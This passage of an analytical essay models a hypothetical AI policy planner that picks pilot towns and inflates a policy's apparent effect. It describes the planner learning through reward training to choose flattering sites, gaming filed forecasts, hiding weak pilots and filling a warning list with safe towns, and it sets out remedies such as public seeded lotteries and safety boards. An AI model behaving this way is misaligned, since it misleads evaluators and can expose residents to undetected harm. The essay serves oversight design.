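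That difference looks small partly because the reported effects contain chance errors that nobody could forecast. Where Vivalt could remove these errors, Astra's average squared error was 55 per cent lower than the simple prediction's. The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful, as their errors were larger where they had given wider ranges.

Earlier studies had found similar skill in survey experiments, where people read a text and answer questions. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 such experiments, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used data from 210 past experiments to show that training on such data can improve these simulations. But a model can give realistic answers without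 correctly predicting how a policy changes them, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues.

Scores on published trials can also be too high because the model may have read the results in training, a problem known as leakage. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports an accuracy of 78 per cent on 276 experiments from the economics literature. If each question had two possible answers, a model that had memorised 56 per cent of the results and guessed the rest at random would also score about 78 per cent.

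Vivalt guarded against this by using only papers that came out after each model's training data ended and excluding those whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press. The forecasts still beat the simple prediction after Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with the most accurately forecast. Hewitt and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies.

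Leakage makes a model look better at forecasting new policies than it is, but remembered results could still help a planner choose flattering sites. If the policy were a letter about household energy use, a planner trained on Allcott's study could recall that customers of non-profit utilities in wealthy, environmentally minded areas saved the most energy. It could then run the pilot there without forecasting anything.

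### From ranking policies to ranking towns

A model can be good at telling strong policies from weak ones and still know nothing about where a given policy works best. Suppose it predicts the average effect of every policy perfectly but gives the same forecast for every town. The correlation between its forecasts and the true effects in individual towns is then:

*correlation = √[variance between policies ÷ (variance between policies + variance between towns within a policy)]*

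If average effects have a standard deviation of 3 points across policies, and each policy's effects have a standard deviation of 1 point across towns, the correlation between a policy's average effect and its effect in a single town is √(9/10), or about 0.95. Yet the model has no way to choose a favourable town.

Conversely, a model that overstated every effect by 5 points would do badly in a test like Vivalt's but could still rank the towns perfectly. Vivalt's main figures combine questions about different policies, outcomes and groups of people, so they do not show whether the models can predict how effects differ between sites. The experiments that Hewitt and colleagues used had nationally representative samples, so a correlation across their effects does not measure how well a model predicts differences between places.

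Some evidence suggests that language models underestimate such differences. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared survey answers on life satisfaction with four models' predictions. After allowing for income, health, education and work, the real differences between countries ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. All four models predicted much smaller differences, and none reproduced the pattern. This suggests that they could not rank the countries correctly, as they could have if they had only shrunk the differences. However, these were 2025 models predicting how satisfied people are, which is a different task from forecasting how much a policy would change their satisfaction.

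The type of policy may also matter. Chen and colleagues found that predictions were weaker for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The energy letters work partly through a social norm, and Allcott could not predict their effects from household data.

A planner could learn to rank sites from past trials, but few trials are suitable. *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization* (2026) explains that data can show how a policy's effect varies from site to site only if they include people with and without the policy at the same site, however many sites they cover. Even then, the results for each site may be too noisy to rank, as they were for the young men at the JTPA centres. This makes it hard for a planner to learn to rank sites and for an evaluator to tell whether it can. But a planner doesn't need to rank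 sites well to bias a pilot, since a weak link between early adoption and savings was enough to spoil the forecast for the energy letters.

### How a town differs from a benchmark

Choosing four benchmarks out of twenty carries the same risk of bias as choosing four towns out of twenty, but trials are much slower. One analysis by Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, while recruiting the sites for the WIA trial took 18 months. A planner could hardly run 27 pilots in private and publish the best, so it would have to choose its sites in advance and would depend more on its ability to forecast results. Once it had the pilot data, it could search through them as cheaply as the coding agents did.

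Towns can also refuse, and if the planner is free to pick the replacements, each refusal gives it a second chance to choose.

The most important difference between choosing benchmarks and choosing trial sites is that a failed pilot can leave residents worse off, so a planner may have a good reason to start where it expects the policy to help. An evaluator who finds that the planner chose promising towns cannot tell from this alone whether it chose them to protect residents or to flatter the policy. The omitted sites are also harder to check. Anyone with the code can run a method on the sixteen benchmarks that a research system passed over, but the policy's effect in the other towns stays unknown until someone runs a trial there.

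## An AI planner with a free choice of sites: a worked example and its remedies

A planner that can forecast where its policy works best could make the policy's effect look more than a quarter larger than it is, even if its forecasts are only moderately accurate. The planner and the 111 towns in this section are hypothetical, but the average effect and its spread between towns come from the Opower trials.

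### Picking the ten most promising towns

The planner forecasts the policy's effect in each of the 111 towns and runs the pilot in the ten with the highest forecasts. The true effects average 1.31 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 points. That is the spread of 0.45 that Allcott measured, less the part that comes from sampling noise. The pilot will then, on average, overstate the policy's effect by:

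*overstatement = correlation of forecast and true effect × standard deviation of true effects × selection intensity*

The *selection intensity* is how far the chosen towns' average forecast lies above the average for all towns, in standard deviations. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), it equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of towns chosen. Ten out of 111 is 9 per cent, so the cut-off is 1.34 standard deviations above the average, where the curve's height is 0.163. The selection intensity is therefore 0.163 / 0.09, or about 1.8. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd will improve if only the best animals breed.

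The correlation matters because only some of the towns with the highest forecasts are also among those with the largest effects. With a correlation of 0.5, a town whose forecast is one standard deviation above average has a true effect that is, on average, half a standard deviation above average.

| Correlation of forecast and true effect | Overstatement | Average pilot result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.31% |
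| 0.25 | 0.19 points | 1.50% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 points | 1.68% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 points | 1.87% |
| 1 | 0.74 points | 2.05% |

The average of ten towns drawn at random would be unbiased, with a standard error of about 0.13 points from the variation between towns. A forecast with a correlation of only about 0.18 would bias the pilot by that much. With a correlation of 0.5, the planner's choice gives a result that would be reached in only about one in 500 random draws.

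Suppose the policy is worth its cost only if its average effect exceeds 1.5 per cent. An evaluator who accepts the pilot's estimate without adjustment would wrongly approve the policy about 92 per cent of the time if the planner picks the towns, and about 8 per cent of the time if they are drawn by lottery. Doubling the pilot to the twenty most promising towns lowers the overstatement only from 0.37 to 0.30 points.

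The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Allcott's predictions for the later Opower sites did not correlate with the results, and a planner that forecast no better would gain nothing by choosing its sites. But Opower's first ten sites, which nobody had picked by forecasting, had effects 0.36 points above the average. A moderately skilled planner would therefore inflate the estimated effect about as much as Opower's haphazard recruitment did.

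### Learning the choice without meaning to deceive

The planner can learn to choose flattering sites without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose its developers train it on past pilots of similar policies and reward it according to the average effect in the pilot towns. About half of the towns have an experienced welfare office, and the effect averages 1.51 per cent there and 1.11 per cent elsewhere. At first the planner picks towns at random. Each town with an experienced office that it happens to include in place of one without raises the pilot's result, and so the planner's reward, by 0.04 points on average.

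Training makes the planner more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. If it received only one overall score per pilot, the link between experienced towns and reward would stand out from chance after about 18 pilots. If it received each town's result, two pilots might be enough. The planner would then fill its pilots with experienced towns and overstate the effect by 0.20 points.

If asked why it chose its sites, the planner could truthfully say that it picks towns able to deliver the policy well. An evaluator looking for signs of deceit might find none, because nothing in the training refers to what the evaluator believes. Rewarding the planner for approvals instead of pilot results would also teach it to pick such towns, if better results lead to more approvals.

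The developers could instead reward the planner for the average effect across all the towns after national adoption. Choosing pilot towns that flatter its policy would then not directly increase its reward. But the reward would arrive years later, and only for policies that the evaluator adopted.

### When the evaluator knows about the selection

An evaluator who knows how the planner chose could subtract the expected overstatement. Whether the corrected result is better or worse than one from a random town depends on how the effects are distributed. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies an evaluator who must decide from a few observations picked by someone who wants a favourable decision. In the simplest case, that person sees several results and reports only the highest, and the evaluator knows how many results the person saw.

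For a planner that knows the true effects in ten towns and runs its pilot in the best one, the standard formulas for the highest of ten draws give these figures, in standard deviations of the site effects:

| Distribution of site effects | Expected overstatement | Typical error after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| Gumbel (longer upper tail) | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Exponential (longer still) | 1.93 | 1.24 |

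A random town has a typical error of 1.00. With a normal distribution, the selected town is more informative because the best of ten towns varies less than a random town. The best town lies between one and two standard deviations above the average about 62 per cent of the time, while a random town lies within half a standard deviation of the average, an equally wide range, only about 38 per cent of the time. With an exponential distribution, the best town is sometimes far above the others, so its result is less informative about the average. With a Gumbel distribution, which falls between these two cases, the evaluator learns as much from the selected town as from a random one.

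In practice the evaluator could gain little from this. Few people would know the shape of the upper tail, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that when the result is the highest of a very large number of results, a tiny change in the tail can reverse the conclusion. The gain also shrinks when the planner forecasts imperfectly. With a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.5, the typical error after correction is 0.38 points, compared with 0.41 for a random town.

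The evaluator must also know how strong the selection was. Suppose the planner picks ten of the 111 towns, and the correlation between its forecasts and the true effects is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The best single correction is still 0.37 points, but it will be wrong by about 0.22 points whichever correlation is true, which is more than the typical error of a random draw. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about the strength of selection does no great harm, but a lot tends to leave the evaluator worse off.

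An evaluator who suspects nothing isn't always harmed by the planner's choice of site. If the planner reports the result from the better of two towns, the flattering result causes some wrong approvals and prevents some wrong rejections. When the distribution is symmetric and the evaluator starts out undecided, these two effects cancel exactly. A slightly sceptical evaluator gains, because the exaggeration offsets some of the scepticism. But if the planner can choose from a very large number of towns, the unsuspecting evaluator approves almost every policy and learns nothing from the pilots.

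People seem to correct imperfectly for selected samples. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on an earlier version of this model. One participant could select the sample, and another judged the result. The selectors behaved as the theory predicts, but the judges departed from it significantly. The selectors always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

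### Why a lottery can persuade sceptics

A lottery also helps when the evaluator has to convince people who disagree about where the policy works. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model an experimenter who cares about two things, making a good decision by her own beliefs and satisfying an audience with different beliefs. She gives each possible design a score:

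*score = λ × expected result on her own beliefs + (1 − λ) × expected result on the least favourable beliefs in the audience*

If λ (lambda) is 1, she ignores the audience and has no reason to randomise, because she can work out which design would teach her most and a lottery would at best match it. If λ is below 1, any fixed design has a weakness, because someone in the audience may believe that everything depends on the cases it leaves out. A lottery protects against this, since no sceptic can know in advance which cases it will leave out.

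The benefit of randomising depends on the size of the experiment. Banerjee and colleagues measure results as the share of people with a good outcome. They prove that a randomised trial with N participants loses at most 1/√N compared with perfect knowledge, whatever anyone in the audience believes. A fixed design loses at least (1 − λ) × ξ, where λ is the weight the experimenter gives her own beliefs and ξ measures how much the sceptics think the untested cases matter. In one of their examples ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter gives her own beliefs and the audience equal weight, the fixed design then loses at least 1/16, and a randomised trial with more than 256 participants is certain to do better.

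Banerjee and colleagues model who gets the treatment within a trial, and they assume that the participants already represent the population. Their model applies to the choice of towns only by analogy. Ten towns is also a very small sample, and they find that with so few cases a fixed design can be best for an experimenter who mostly trusts her own judgement. They leave out experimenters who want a particular result, because they think randomising is worthwhile even when the experimenter has no such motive. The case for choosing an AI planner's towns by lot therefore rests more on the planner's incentives than on this theorem.

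They observe that people with different beliefs can agree on a lottery beforehand, but that someone will probably object once they see the outcome. This does carry over easily, so the evaluator should get everyone's agreement before the draw and refuse to repeat it afterwards.

### Drawing the towns in public

The most direct remedy is for an outside body to fix the list of target towns and draw the pilot sites itself. The body can use a *random seed*, a number that a computer program turns into a repeatable series of random-looking numbers. It would publish the list in a fixed order, then the program, and then the name of a public source for the seed, such as the winning numbers of a future national lottery draw. Anyone could later rerun the program and check that it gives the same ten towns.

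The order of these steps matters because a planner that can choose the seed can try many and keep the one that selects the most promising towns. The published draw would still look random to anyone who reran it.

| Seeds the planner can try | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 points |
| 100 | 0.16 points |
| 1,000 | 0.20 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 points |
| Free choice of towns | 0.37 points |

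A computer can try a million seeds quickly. The planner would gain just as much if it learned the seed early and could still reorder the list of towns or change the program.

The table is also relevant to the common practice of repeating the random assignment several times and keeping the version in which the treatment and control groups are most alike. Banerjee and colleagues show that this does little harm in a large trial. With N participants, the loss from choosing among K draws is at most 2√(ln K / N), and they suggest no more than 100 draws and no more draws than participants. With ten towns, their rule would allow ten draws, which would already let a planner add 0.10 points. An evaluator who wants the pilot towns to differ in size or region can use a single stratified draw instead.

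An outside body may also have favourites, as the ministers in China did when they gave more experiments to provinces where they had worked. A random draw with a seed that nobody controls protects against this too, but only if the body cannot remove towns from the list after seeing the result. A fixed formula, such as the one that Montiel Olea and colleagues propose, would also take the choice away from the planner, but someone would have to make sure that the planner did not supply the measures of similarity between towns.

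### Forecasts filed before the pilot

The planner could also file its forecast for every town before the pilot begins. This would let the evaluator use the planner's knowledge to remove the bias:

*corrected result = pilot result − (average forecast in pilot towns − average forecast in all towns)*

If the planner honestly forecasts an average of 1.68 per cent in its ten towns and 1.31 per cent across all 111, subtracting the difference corrects a pilot result of 1.68 per cent to 1.31 per cent. The correction works even if every forecast is too high by the same amount, because the subtraction cancels the error.

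A planner that wanted approval would hide the difference, so the evaluator needs to reward accurate forecasts. One way is to penalise the squared distance between each forecast and the result. The expected penalty is then:

*expected penalty = variance that the planner cannot forecast + (filed forecast − honest forecast)²*

The second term is zero only if the planner files what it expects. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance it cannot forecast is about 0.13. If it expects an effect of 1.31 in a town but files 1.68, the expected penalty doubles to about 0.26.

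This fails if the planner also picks the pilot towns. It could file an honest forecast for each of its ten towns and 1.68 for each of the other 101. The pilot would not test those 101 forecasts, so the planner would not be penalised for them. The evaluator's correction would be close to zero, and the pilot would still seem to show an effect of 1.68 per cent.

The evaluator can close this gap by choosing some of the towns at random, since the planner then risks a penalty for every false forecast. If five of the ten towns are chosen by lottery, their results should average about 1.3 per cent, far below the planner's forecast of 1.68 per cent. But with only five towns the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so one pilot would often fail to expose the false forecast. A record of forecasts over several pilots would be better evidence.

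Scoring the planner on accuracy also creates problems. A planner that gains more from approval than it loses in penalties will accept the penalties. If it helps run the pilot, it could also make its forecasts come true by holding back support in towns doing better than it predicted. And if it picks the sites, it will prefer towns where it's already sure of the result, but Gechter and colleagues found that trials are most informative where the result is uncertain.

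### An opponent who picks some of the towns

The evaluator could instead invite an opponent of the policy, human or AI, to pick half of the pilot towns. The planner's five most promising towns would overstate the effect by about 0.42 points. If the opponent forecasts as well as the planner and the effects are spread evenly around the average, the opponent's five would understate it by the same amount, and the average of all ten would be right. If the opponent's forecasts correlate at only 0.3 with the true effects, the average would still be too high by about 0.09 points.

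Looking at the two halves separately also helps the evaluator. In the second case, the planner's towns would average 1.73 per cent and the opponent's 1.06, which would show how much the effect varies and where it is weak.

Di Tillio and colleagues give another reason to listen to an opponent. They prove that if deliberately choosing the best cases leaves an informed evaluator worse off than a random choice would, deliberately choosing the worst leaves the evaluator better off, and vice versa. In the exponential example, the best of ten towns was a poor guide to the average, but the worst of ten has a typical error only a tenth as large as a random town's. This is because the effects in that example have a fixed lower limit, and the worst town is usually close to it.

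They also analyse a rule from jury trials that lets lawyers on each side reject some jurors. To choose a town this way, a lottery would pick eleven, and the planner and the opponent would each strike out five. If both knew the true effects, the planner would remove the five towns with the weakest effects and the opponent the five with the strongest, leaving the middle one. If the effects are normally distributed, that town's typical error is about 0.15 points, compared with 0.41 for a random town.

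Most of this advantage disappears with realistic forecasts. If both sides rank the towns by the same forecasts, with a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.37 points. If the opponent knows nothing and strikes towns at random from the six the planner left, the result is too high by 0.14 points on average. Repeating the procedure in ten groups of eleven towns would reduce the chance error but not that bias. A weak opponent therefore makes the pilot look more balanced than it is, and the planner would gain from helping to choose the opponent. Two copies of the same AI model might also make poor opponents if training has given them the same interest in approval.

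### What a fair draw leaves open

Even if the planner has no influence on the draw, it may control what happens before and after it. The examples in this table again use 111 towns and forecasts with a correlation of 0.5. In the last row, the planner acts on the towns' true results.

| What the planner controls | Example | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | It excludes the 30 towns with the lowest forecasts | 0.09 points |
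| Strata | It has five towns drawn from the 20 most promising and five from the rest, then takes a plain average | 0.12 points |
| Offers to towns | The three least promising of the ten drawn refuse, and a lottery replaces them | 0.07 points |
| Offers and replacements | The same three refuse, and the planner picks the replacements | 0.20 points |
| Stopping | It stops the three weakest pilots and leaves them out | 0.19 points |

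Eligibility rules are the hardest to police because many are reasonable. A planner could exclude towns without a digital benefits system, for example, and those might also be the towns where the policy works worst. The evaluator can limit the damage by applying the policy only to towns that were on the list for the draw. A planner whose goal is national adoption then gains nothing by leaving towns out.

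The bias from strata disappears if the evaluator weights each stratum by the number of towns in it, as the researchers did in the WIA trial. The outside body should publish the weights before the results come in, or the planner could propose whichever weights suit it.

Publishing refusals shows which towns declined. If the planner has also filed its forecasts, the evaluator can check whether those towns had low forecasts. But a published refusal does not show how hard the planner tried to persuade the town. The planner could offer generous terms to promising towns and require the others to fill in a long form. The outside body should therefore make the same offer to every town and draw replacement towns in advance.

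The planner can also influence the result through timing, for example by measuring in the most favourable month. A job scheme may look better if the pilot begins as local employers start hiring, and a letter about energy use may have a larger effect in some seasons than in others. Allcott measured the effect at every Opower site over its whole first year so that seasons and trial length would not distort the comparison. The evaluator can prevent the planner from choosing a favourable time by setting the start date and the measurement period before the draw.

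A random draw also does not stop the planner from giving the pilot towns extra money or staff, as Chinese officials appear to have done. Preventing this requires a fixed budget per person and an outside check on spending. Montiel Olea and colleagues allow for effects that change after a pilot, but they assume that nobody knows in which direction. They leave open how far their results would hold if effects predictably fell, as they would if the planner had given the pilot towns extra support.

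Stopping weak pilots can hide more than the table suggests. Di Tillio and colleagues find that with a normal distribution, an evaluator who knows about the selection gains when someone reports the highest of a known number of results, but loses when someone reports only results above a cut-off. Suppose the planner reports a pilot only if its effect exceeds 1.2 per cent. If the true average over all the towns is 1.31, the reported pilots will average 1.57. If it is only 0.90, they will average 1.44. A 0.41-point difference in the policy's real effect therefore appears as only 0.13 points in the reports.

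The planner would stop about 39 per cent of its pilots in the first case and 77 per cent in the second, and the number of stopped pilots would reveal what it was doing. The evaluator should therefore count every pilot that starts and include its last available result. But banning early stops would be dangerous, because a pilot that is hurting people ought to end. An independent safety board could make that decision, so that the planner could neither keep a harmful pilot going nor end one that was merely disappointing.

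### Harms that ten random towns would miss

A random draw gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but it can easily miss a harm that occurs in only a few places. Suppose the policy harms people in six of the 111 towns. The chance that ten random towns include none of the six is:

*(101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (111 × 110 × 109 × 108 × 107 × 106) = 0.56*

So the pilot would miss the harm more than half the time. About 35 per cent of the time it would include only one harmed town, which an evaluator might dismiss as a fluke. The pilot would need 43 towns to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmed town. A planner that could foresee the harm and picked the ten most promising towns would be even worse than the lottery at detecting it, because it would avoid all six harmed towns.

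The outside body can improve the odds of finding harm by including places where it seems more likely. Suppose it makes a warning list of 20 towns with high poverty or weak public services, then draws four pilot towns from that list and six from the other 91. With the right weights, the standard error of the estimated average effect rises only slightly, from 0.13 points to about 0.14. Whether the pilot finds the harm depends on how well the warning list predicts where it occurs.

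Including these towns puts more of their residents at risk during the pilot. If all six harmed towns are on the list, the pilot will include 1.2 of them on average, compared with 0.5 under the plain lottery. But if the pilot misses the harm, the policy will reach all six towns. The last column of the next table adds up both kinds of harm, assuming that one harmed town in the pilot is enough for the evaluator to find the cause and protect the remaining ones, and that the evaluator otherwise adopts the policy everywhere.

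| How the ten towns are drawn | Chance of missing all six | Average number of towns harmed |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery from all 111 | 56% | 3.9 |
| With the warning list, if it contains all six | 21% | 2.4 |
| With the warning list, if it contains three of the six | 40% | 3.2 |
| With the warning list, if it contains none of the six | 66% | 4.3 |

On these assumptions, deliberately including vulnerable towns prevents more harm than it causes, as long as the list of them is reasonably good. A bad list is worse than none, and a planner that writes the list could exploit this by filling it with safe towns, appearing cautious while making the harm harder to find.

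The calculation also assumes that harming one town is acceptable if it spares others, and that town's residents may disagree. If the likely harm is severe or permanent, such as losing a home, the better average would not justify the pilot. For milder harms, the pilot can begin with a small number of people in each vulnerable town, compensate anyone it leaves worse off and give the safety board the power to stop it. However, a trial with few people may be too imprecise to show the harm.

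A planner could also cite the same concern for residents as a reason to keep vulnerable towns out of the pilot. That may be right, but those residents still face the risk if the policy reaches them later without a trial. A town that is too vulnerable for the pilot should therefore stay out of the national programme until there is a safe way to test the policy there.
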